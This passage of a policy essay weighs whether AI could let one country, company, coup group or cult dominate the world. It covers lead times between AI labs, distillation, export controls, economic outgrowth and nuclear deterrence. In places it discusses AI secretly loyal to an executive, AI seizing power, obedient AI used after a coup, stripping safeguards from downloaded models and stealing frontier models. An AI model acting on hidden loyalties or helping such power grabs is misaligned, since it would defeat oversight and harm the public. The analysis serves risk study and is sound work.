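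The companies promise controls to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended", which leaves open whose intentions count. An AI that was secretly loyal to a chief executive would be behaving as he intended. An auditor who only checked whether the company's own controls were working might never look for that loyalty. The accord's commitments also apply only to companies, so they do nothing to stop a president from demanding AI that obeys him alone.

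Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes two other federal measures. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their public release, apparently because of their hacking abilities. The system could miss a danger Forethought describes, in which a company keeps its most powerful AI for internal use and only a few people can use it. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on the risks and opportunities within 120 days. Its stated purpose is to keep the United States in the lead.

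Anthropic has tried something closer to Forethought's rule about hacking. In 2026, it decided that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous for public release because the model could find and exploit software weaknesses by itself. Anthropic gave early access to a group of organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar AI. This made a hacking attack harder, but it also meant that a private company decided who could defend themselves first.

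## The view that no single actor will be able to dominate

A group could lock in its values worldwide only by pulling far ahead of everyone else, whether it was a foreign dictatorship or a few plotters inside an AI company. Some people doubt that any group will. They expect several AI developers to keep pace with one another, factories and institutions to change slowly, and nuclear weapons to keep protecting the countries that have them. If they're right, it matters much less who builds transformative AI first, so its arrival date matters less too.

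Althaus and colleagues point out that the world has had several independent powers for essentially all of history. Even after the Cold War, when the United States had no equal, North Korea and Iran kept their sovereignty and their nuclear programmes. No AI developer today has an insurmountable lead.

### Why powerful AI might spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a fast takeoff. They compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies like electricity, which changed almost everything, but over decades.

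Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing a technology from using it. Narayanan illustrates the stages with language models. The model itself is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and much later people might rearrange their lives around software made just for them. Each stage has its own speed limit. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they redesigned the whole factory. A later essay, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, lists limits on AI, including the need to build products, change how organisations work and deal with regulation.

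Dean Ball, who helped write the White House's AI action plan, reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. He told Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that he sees an 80 to 90 percent chance of general superintelligence within 20 years. But he doesn't expect it to take over the world overnight, because putting AI into physical systems means replacing equipment and building infrastructure, which takes decades. He also worries that the American military is adopting AI too slowly.

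Ball mainly argues against the idea that AI itself will seize power, but the same delays would affect a person using AI. Someone whose AI designed a much better weapon would still have to build factories, test the weapon and produce enough units to matter. Rivals could use that time to copy the design or prepare a defence.

He also hopes that openly available AI models will keep power dispersed. He worries about concentrated power, and says an OpenAI worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem". He compares this to South Korea, where he says about 30 families own companies responsible for roughly 60 percent of GDP.

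The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. The slow-adoption argument is weaker when applied to lock-in because it describes the average user. A hospital has to worry about lawsuits and patient safety, but a group planning to seize power can ignore regulations and use AI wherever it helps most, including for hacking a rival's systems, which doesn't require a new factory. The delays are a better argument against a sudden transformation of the whole economy than against a sudden shift in military power.

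Ball objects to people who assume that superintelligence could "do anything", but a critic argues in *What if superintelligence is just weak* that it would only have to be better than we are to defeat us. For example, an AI that needed five years to build an army could still win if its opponents needed fifteen.

### Deterrence and the forecasts

Nuclear weapons could protect a country that has fallen behind in everything else. If a nuclear power had 600 warheads, roughly as many as China, and the leader in AI could stop 99 percent of them, six would still get through. The leader would also have to rely on a defence never tested in a real war, and it would lose several cities if the defence failed.

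Aschenbrenner answered that better sensors and drones could disable the missiles before launch. The blogger Zvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, also thinks that strong enough AI could presumably upend nuclear deterrence. This seems possible, but the AI would have to be very capable. Even one that gave its owner the world's best army might fail to detect a few enemy submarines, so deterrence could survive well into the period when AI is transforming everything else.

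In January 2026, forecasters gave a 74 percent chance of a multipolar outcome, which seems to support this view. But the group is small. Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) had 59 forecasters in November 2025. An older copy of the page, with 54 forecasters, showed a 50 percent chance of a singleton, with a range from 17 to 74 percent. A small play-money market, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, gave a 64 percent chance that one superintelligence would become more powerful than any single government. A superintelligence could do that without controlling the world, so this forecast doesn't strictly contradict the multipolar one.

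"Singleton" is also a broader term than "dictator". In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes a world in which everybody has adopted the same self-enforcing moral code. Some of the remaining 26 percent could therefore be a peaceful world order that no single group imposed. The 74 percent could also include bad outcomes, because some of the powers in a world with several could be terrible.

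### How a country could win without a war

In 2014, Bostrom took the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage seriously mainly because takeoff might be fast. In a fast enough takeoff, two projects that looked evenly matched a year earlier could end up far apart in capabilities.

Metaculus forecasters disagree widely about how long it would take to get from weakly general AI to superintelligence. In October 2026, their median was 28 months, with a range from about 8 to 117 months. A six-month lead would cover most of an 8-month takeoff but only about a fifth of a 28-month one.

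In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson describes how a country could dominate the world without attacking anybody or breaking any international norms, by growing until the rest of the world was economically irrelevant. Nuclear deterrence would be less useful against this, because it's hard to threaten nuclear war over another country's growth rate. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative, and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

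If two economies both grow by 3 percent a year, one that starts eight times bigger stays eight times bigger. But Davidson thinks growth might keep accelerating after AGI, because a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would be extra workers and produce still more output. He uses a simple equation for a country's output after time *t*:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the country's starting output and *k* is a constant, the same for every country. Under this equation, an economy twice as big grows twice as fast. If two blocs start with 52 and 48 percent of world output, the larger one will have about 65 percent by the time its economy has grown tenfold, and about 90 percent by the time it has grown a hundredfold. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe the period before growth reaches physical limits.

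Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade extensively grow together. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading with other countries, they could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks the leading country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

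He considers this plausible for the United States. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold around the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. (The eightfold rise has to apply to American output relative to the rest of the world's, which gives 73 percent, because eight times a 25 percent share would be 200 percent.) The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

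No country is self-sufficient, though. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building chip-making machines. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if economies were doubling every year, it might make up the loss quickly. The leading country could also separate gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate a trade deal that let it keep pulling ahead.

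### Can the leader keep its technology to itself?

Davidson finds the objection that countries behind the leader can copy its technology fairly convincing. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century because they could adopt technology that others had already invented. He thinks OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made it much easier to build similar systems, even though OpenAI kept the model itself secret. If a company sells access to its AI, rivals can train their own models on its answers. They can also take apart any robot or chip they manage to buy.

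Ordinary business would spread the technology too. Suppose American companies have the best AI but most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. The companies might profit most by having the AI tell German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. Those robots would then build more robots there. The American government could ban this, but it would give up an enormous amount of money, and American companies might lose the business to Chinese competitors.

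A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks secrets would be much easier to keep once AI does the research, because spies can't infiltrate a company with no human employees and it should be easier to stop a group of AIs from leaking than a whole industry of people. They also think even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a big enough head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This is a good answer to worries about spies, but it doesn't address the German robots, which spread because the leader's own companies want to sell things.

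So the leading country has to want dominance enough to stop its own companies from trading. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough for this, and thinks many Americans would object to making everyone poorer, themselves included, to dominate other democracies. He thinks dominance might still happen if a coalition of democracies extended today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries, or if a small group staged a coup and used obedient AI to run the economy as it liked.

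The possibility of a coup is a problem for people who find the multipolar view reassuring. Competition between American companies is one of the main things that would spread AI technology, and a successful coup would end that competition. The people most likely to attempt world domination might also be the best able to keep their technology from spreading.

Davidson also considers whether a coalition would be afraid to set a precedent. If 51 equal members can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to start. But a shared ideology could reassure them, and a single country wouldn't have this problem if its government could stop anyone from breaking away.

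### What five years of exclusivity would buy

We can see how much copying matters without accelerating growth. Suppose a country has a quarter of world output and grows by 30 percent a year, while everybody else grows by 3 percent. It starts with a third as much output as the rest combined. To reach 90 percent of the total, it needs nine times as much, so the ratio has to rise by a factor of 27:

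ln 27 / ln(1.30 / 1.03) ≈ 14.2 years

Now suppose that the others learn how to match its growth after five years. The ratio at that point is:

(1/3) × (1.30 / 1.03)⁵ ≈ 1.07

This gives the leader about 52 percent of world output, and its share stays there if everyone grows at the same rate from then on. The table shows the leader's final share for other periods of exclusivity.

| Years before the others match its growth | Leader's final share of world output |
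|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 15 | 92% |

A country with 30 or 40 percent of world output would be the strongest power, but the United States has held roughly that share without being able to dictate to everybody else. The leader's position looks overwhelming only after about a decade of exclusive access to transformative AI.

Thirty percent growth is also a bold assumption, since it implies that the world economy grows by almost 10 percent in the first year. In October 2026, the 35 Metaculus users who had made a forecast expected world growth of about 7.4 percent five years after AGI. If a leader with a quarter of world output accounted for all the growth above 3 percent, it would grow by about 21 percent a year and need around 21 years to reach 90 percent of world output.

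On the other hand, the calculation may overstate the others' chances, because it assumes they can keep the leader from pulling further ahead by matching its growth rate. If Davidson is right that bigger economies will grow faster, a leader that reached 52 percent and then cut off trade could keep gaining, even if everyone else had the same technology. Whether five years is enough therefore depends on whether bigger economies do grow faster.

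Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever collects the rest would have far more resources than everyone else. Davidson isn't sure that a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of those resources, since other countries would have good reason to resist. But a country with 90 percent of world output could claim 90 percent of the solar system and keep it, even after everyone else had caught up technologically.

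Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It might start with $1 trillion of factories and robots, against about $400 trillion elsewhere. If this equipment could copy itself every month, the company would have $512 trillion after nine months. But he estimated that just after AGI, doubling would take about a year, which would leave the company with only about $1.7 trillion by then. In a later note, he said faster doubling was more plausible once AI had finished rapidly improving its own software. He still considers a company less likely than a country to outgrow the world.

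### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites this as a reason to doubt that one country would keep superintelligence to itself. It argues that Chinese labs would probably follow closely behind American ones, unless the first superintelligence immediately gave its owner a decisive advantage.

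The American stockpile was tiny for most of those four years.

| End of year | American nuclear weapons (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

Even these figures overstate what the United States could have done at short notice. In April 1947, David Lilienthal, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, told President Truman that the country had no assembled bombs ready for use.

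Some people wanted to exploit the American nuclear monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, argued soon after the war that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of them. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, privately favoured threatening to destroy Soviet cities unless the Soviets left Berlin and eastern Germany.

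Truman never did this, and it probably wouldn't have worked. In May 1949, a military committee reviewed a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but wouldn't by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The plan called for 133 bombs, more than twice as many as the United States had at the end of 1948.

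Winning would also have meant occupying the largest country in the world. The United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and its voters did not want another war. Many officials also thought starting one would be wrong. They believed they had more time than they did. In 1948 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but spies had already given the Soviets detailed plans, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki.

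Even with its nuclear monopoly, the United States didn't get its way in smaller disputes. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the Soviets began to blockade West Berlin that June. Meanwhile, the United States was spending billions of dollars to rebuild the economies of Western Europe rather than trying to outgrow every other country.

This is encouraging, but AI could be different. Unlike an atomic bomb, AI can help design its successor, so a lead in AI might widen during the same four years. A bomb also can't govern a city, but obedient AI and robots might be able to do the policing and administration for which Truman would have needed millions of soldiers.

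The American nuclear monopoly after the Second World War belonged to an elected government that mostly didn't want to rule the world. We don't know what Stalin would have done with it, and the thought of Hitler having it is even more worrying. The monopoly is therefore fairly good evidence that a reluctant country with a few bombs won't dominate everyone, but poor evidence about whether a fanatic with AI that keeps improving would.

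In one respect, an AI monopoly is harder to keep than the American monopoly on the atomic bomb was. Soviet spies could steal the bomb's design, but the Soviets still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who stole a finished AI model could use it as soon as they had enough chips to run it.

### Extremists with a small share of the world

Even if nobody can dominate the world, extremists might be able to keep a small part of it forever. Althaus and colleagues think fanaticism is more likely to die out than to take over everything, but they warn that many plausible futures lie in between, including some in which several powers persist and one or more is fanatical.

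People living under such a regime would have little chance of removing it. Peaceful protest has brought down many governments, including those of the Philippines in 1986 and Tunisia in 2011, but neither of these two was fanatical. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 partly because Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to liberalise the Soviet Union. No protest movement removed Stalin, Mao, the Nazis or the Khmer Rouge, and obedient AI would make resistance even harder.

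That leaves outsiders to remove a tyranny, but whatever protects small democracies from conquest would also protect small tyrannies. Nuclear weapons already protect North Korea. If defence becomes much easier than attack, as MacAskill thinks it might in space, even an alliance with 99 percent of the world's resources might not be able to remove a regime with the other 1 percent, at least not without losses it was unwilling to accept. Open models, which Ball hopes will disperse power, could also protect tyrannies, since they would be available to regimes that could never have built such AI themselves.

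Outsiders might not want to intervene even if they could. Most countries respect national sovereignty, usually for good reasons, and many people worry that interfering abroad is a form of colonialism. Rivalry between larger powers can also discourage intervention. When Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in 1979, after years of Khmer Rouge attacks across the border, China responded by invading Vietnam, and the Khmer Rouge kept Cambodia's seat at the United Nations with American support. If the victims were digital minds, outsiders might also disagree about whether those minds could be harmed.

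People who ask only who will win the race to transformative AI miss these outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2 percent chance of fanatics controlling the whole world permanently and a 20 percent chance of them permanently controlling 5 percent of it. Their expected share of the future is then:

(0.02 × 100%) + (0.20 × 5%) = 3%

A third of this comes from worlds in which nobody dominates. Althaus and colleagues worry that if civilisation spreads into space, even 1 percent of that civilisation could contain more suffering than Earth has ever had. *The polarity problem* suggests that a world with several superintelligences is likely to be safer for humanity than a world with one, because humans are less likely to lose power to AI. That may be true overall, but it wouldn't help people trapped in an enclave whose human rulers were firmly in control.

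How much harm an enclave would do depends on more than its size. Neighbours might pay its rulers to treat people better or let them leave, and an enclave that anyone could leave would be much less worrying. But fanatics tend to reject compromise, and an enclave could also threaten its neighbours. Althaus and colleagues don't conclude that everyone else should crush fanatics whatever the consequences, because such an absolute policy could itself start a war.

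The arrival date still matters if no single actor can dominate. If AI makes every government much harder to remove at around the same time, it will preserve whichever ones exist then. Today that would include only three clearly fanatical states, but in 1942 it would have included Nazi Germany.

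## How long a lead in AI lasts and who can catch up

If AI makes every regime harder to remove, a fanatical government could keep control of its own country without leading in AI. To impose its values on the rest of the world, it would have to take the lead and keep it. The case for an early arrival assumes that open societies have a lead they might lose, and the case for a late one assumes that extremists won't catch up in the meantime. Both depend on how long leads in AI last.

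### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure a lead by how long ago the leader's AI was as good as the follower's is today. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, measured the lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January.

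Edwards and Emberson used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind wasn't significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. This standard is generous, and the lag grew to six months when they required the open model to have the higher score outright.

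The true gap may be even larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two kinds of test and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The leading companies also don't always release their best AI.

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the gap between open and closed models isn't the same as the gap between China and the United States. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

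The lag also depends on the task. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison of open and closed models' hacking skills. On 70 short tasks, the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. But in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 only got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seem to be getting closer.

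DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, was five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put it about eight months behind on a broader set of tests. Both numbers are valid, but anyone who quotes one should say what the tests measured.

AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that two American models made in April 2026. Later in July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, and found it significantly worse at hacking than the latest frontier models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model beat GLM-5.2 but couldn't manage the hardest kinds of exploit. How far behind a follower looks can therefore depend on whether it is tested just before or just after the leader makes a jump.

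A widely reported figure for the American lead in AI, 2.7 percent, doesn't measure how many months China needs to catch up. The Next Web (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to that level. The figure probably comes from Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. In March 2026, the best American model had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7 percent of 1,464. But Arena ratings, like chess ratings, have no natural zero, so a percentage of one means very little. A 39-point gap means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time, which is useful for choosing a chatbot.

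American companies may also be further ahead than their public models suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The extra two months are one writer's guess, but a total lead of six to nine months fits most of the evidence. That is much shorter than the lead of one to three years that Aschenbrenner compared to the Gulf War.

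### How followers catch up

Chinese AI labs are closer to American ones than their computing power would predict. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation, or training a model on a rival model's answers.

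The AI policy researcher Helen Toner told the US Senate in April 2026 that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models (Toner 2026). According to ChinaTalk, a later campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges and concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. CNAS (2026) points out that a company can copy the particular skills it wants from a model by choosing its questions carefully.

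Some writers think distillation matters less than this. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that it is useful for getting a model started but far from the main reason for Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges the effect of the three campaigns to be very mixed. ChinaTalk itself calls the evidence behind IFP's estimate of six and a half months scarce, and the real figure could easily be three months or nine.

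Even without distillation, being second saves a lot of money. A lab that is a few months behind can read about methods that have already worked and skip the ones that failed. It can buy training data for a fraction of what the leader paid when the data was new. It can also benefit from gossip among researchers and theft by spies. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist riding behind the leader to save energy.

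The comparison also suggests that a company that depends on copying can get close to the leader but can't pass it by copying alone. The followers' speed depends partly on what the leader does. If American companies waited an extra six months before releasing each model, their Chinese competitors would lose about six months of new models to learn from.

American companies have started to make copying harder. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects people to find ways around them. When a model writes software, customers still have to see the code and many of the steps the model took, and a rival can check copied code just by running it.

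### Chips and export controls

Followers stay behind mainly because they are short of chips. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis in which the United States had about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China had 14 percent, a ratio of about five to one. IFP's ratio of 16 to one differs because it compares what the top labs can use, whereas the Federal Reserve compared countries.

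China's own chips won't close the gap soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, that is only 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

Huawei's worst problem is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. In Epoch AI's projections, Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same period, the computing Nvidia gets from each gigabyte rises from almost three times Huawei's to nine times. Multiplying the two ratios for each year gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total computing output in 2026 and still about 100 times in 2028.

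American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but until recently they could apparently get around the shortage by renting time on the same chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the world's top importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

A US rule meant to stop this took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to a Chinese company. The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less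 than 1 percent of what Huawei has at Horinger. The same limit applies to companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries. Exporters also need a licence for nearly all advanced chips going to Brazil and the four Asian countries above, unless the buyer is American.

Officials will decide on licences for these data centres case by case, so the rule could be strict or lenient (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). Data centres that already serve the restricted companies must get a licence within 90 days or face limits on future exports. It's too early to measure any effect on Chinese AI, but *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

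Anthropic claims that tighter controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, but its estimate isn't outlandish, since IFP expects a 13-month lead from computing power alone. A policy change could shrink the lead. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

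These rules do very little to restrict small groups, because they depend on where a company has its headquarters. A cult based in France, for example, could rent the same chips without needing permission.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The leader could also pull away if its AI sped up the company's research. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its AI, Claude, had "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It has also said that it hasn't found a sustained doubling of its overall rate of progress.

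These two findings are more compatible than they might seem. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). To double the speed, AI would have to halve the total time, which includes waiting for experiments to finish. The real speed-up from leading 26 percent of the work is probably smaller than 1.35, because Claude still needs time and supervision.

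Progress across the whole field has sped up, though. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI connects this with new kinds of models and training. Followers can copy these, so the speedup doesn't necessarily make a lead last longer. People still do most of the research that might put a company ahead. When Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own staff's work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

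If one company did achieve a sustained doubling of its speed of AI progress and kept it to itself, the usual measure of its lead, which is how long ago it had the AI its rival has now, would understate how long the rival needs to catch up. Suppose the company starts seven months ahead and then improves twice as fast as before for a year, while its rival continues at the old speed. By the usual measure, its lead grows from seven months to nine and a half, but the rival would need 19 months at its own speed to reach the leader's current AI.

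The longer figure is the one that matters to someone worried about domination. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 focuses on how long one country needs to develop what another already has, because that time could determine who controls the future. The rival will probably also get AI that speeds up research, but somewhat later.

### What a month is worth

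A lead of seven months sounds the same in any year, but it's worth more when AI is improving quickly. One way to see this is to look at the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. If that length doubles every *d* months, a lead of *m* months makes the leader's tasks longer by a factor of:

2^(m/d)

The table compares Edwards and Emberson's figure of four months, the seven-month average gap between the United States and China, and the 13 months that IFP expects without distillation.

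| Task length doubles every | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 13-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 2 times | 3.6 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 3.4 times | 9.5 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times | about 8,200 times |

If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, a group seven months ahead will have AI that can do a bit more than three days' work when its rival's can do one. That is a big commercial advantage, but it doesn't look like enough to conquer anybody. If the length doubled every month, the same lead would separate a day's work from about half a working year's. Somebody who believes in a very fast takeoff can therefore accept every measurement above and still think the leader will end up far ahead.

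A country whose AI can work alone for 16 times as long as a rival's doesn't have an army 16 times as strong, because it still needs chips to run many copies of the AI and factories to build what the AI designs. But a small lead could matter enormously if it crossed some threshold. If breaking into a missile system took 20 hours of skilled work, an AI that could manage 25 hours might succeed where one limited to 15 would fail.

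This may be why nobody has a convincing answer to how big a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted America further ahead, and none had a clear number.

### Could a small extremist group build its own?

China has a huge economy and many of the world's best AI researchers, but it's still months behind. A small extremist group would have a much harder time catching up. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. That is more than North Korea's GDP.

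Take a rich cult that spends $40 million a year on computing, a thousandth of Anthropic's budget. IFP's estimate implies that having a sixteenth of the leader's computing power costs a developer about 13 months. If every further factor of 16 costs another 13 months, the cult's lag would be:

13 × (ln 1000 / ln 16) ≈ 32 months

The length of tasks AI can do is doubling every four months, so with a 32-month lead, the leader's AI could do tasks 256 times as long as the cult's. Even this estimate is optimistic for the cult. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold each year, so the cult would need $160 million next year and $640 million the year after to stay 32 months behind. It would also have to find excellent engineers willing to join.

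*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better chips and algorithms. The access effect is that training AI to any fixed level gets cheaper, so more groups can afford that level over time. The performance effect is that everyone gets better AI for the money they already spend. The biggest spenders benefit from this too and will usually discover new abilities first. A cult that waits for AI to get cheaper may therefore be able to afford today's abilities eventually, but the biggest spenders will probably have better ones by then.

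Waiting could therefore help the cult kill people, but not overtake its rivals. Pilz, Heim and Brown say governments can prepare defences between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its spread. AISI's measurements suggest this gap might be only four to seven months for hacking.

### Using somebody else's AI

Downloading an open-weight model would be far cheaper for the cult. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attacks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and its developer can't monitor what they do with it or take it back. A group with almost no money can therefore get AI that is only months behind the frontier, instead of years.

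An open model could help a cult commit a terrible crime, but I can't see how it could give the cult a lead. Everyone else can download the same model, and the cult's enemies would also have newer AI and many more chips.

Stealing the newest model would be more useful, especially if its developer hadn't released it yet. On the day of the theft, the thieves could match the leader and be ahead of every other company. But the developer would still have its copy, its staff and its data centres. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months and the thieves can't improve the stolen model, the developer's newest model will handle tasks eight times as long after a year. The thieves would have to act very quickly or keep stealing newer models. A state with plenty of chips could make much better use of a stolen model than a cult with a few hundred.

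Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway, provides some evidence about how a rich and committed group copes with advanced technology. For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members who had worked on the cult's weapons. Its biological weapons programme failed even though the cult had plenty of money, trained scientists and its own facilities, and the police mostly left it alone for years. Its chemical programme was more successful and killed people, but the cult had trouble delivering the deadly chemicals it made.

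Danzig and colleagues found that Aum's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and pay for its weapons programmes, but distorted how members developed the weapons and judged their progress. This resembles the argument that fanaticism makes people bad at science. But the cult also kept going after repeated failures and accidents that might have stopped a more cautious group, so its fanaticism wasn't purely a handicap.

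Aum is only one case, and good AI might have supplied some of the practical skill its scientists lacked. But even a much deadlier attack wouldn't have put the cult in charge of Japan. The police arrested its leader within two months of the subway attack.

### Taking over the leader

A group that takes over a leading company, or the state that controls it, avoids most of these problems because it also gains the company's lead. An extremist who took over the leading American company in late 2026 would start six to nine months ahead of China, a position that a cult with a billion dollars couldn't buy.

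He might not keep it for long. Employees could leave for competitors or refuse to work, and other countries could stop selling him the equipment needed to make new chips. The company would still need those employees because its AI so far leads only part of the research. If AI eventually did nearly all of the research, their departure would matter much less.

The captor could also extend his lead through secrecy. Followers stay close partly because American companies sell access to their models and publish some of their methods. A dictator who didn't care about revenue could stop both. If IFP is right about distillation, ending it would eventually increase China's lag from about seven months to 13, even if the captor's AI improved no faster. His competitors might not know how far ahead he was, because they would no longer have new models to test.

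## Whether open societies keep their advantages as AI advances

Leads in AI last for months, but the argument for waiting concerns what will happen over decades. It assumes that open societies will keep outperforming closed ones and will stay open. Past evidence supports the first assumption fairly well, but the second looks less certain than it did ten years ago. All of the evidence comes from a world in which governments needed large numbers of people to work and fight for them.

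### What democracy has been worth

Democracies are richer than dictatorships on average, but that could be because rich countries tend to become democratic. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) tried to separate cause from effect using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, which included 122 changes to democracy and 71 changes back. They found that 25 years after a country becomes democratic, its GDP per person is about 20 percent higher than it would have been under dictatorship.

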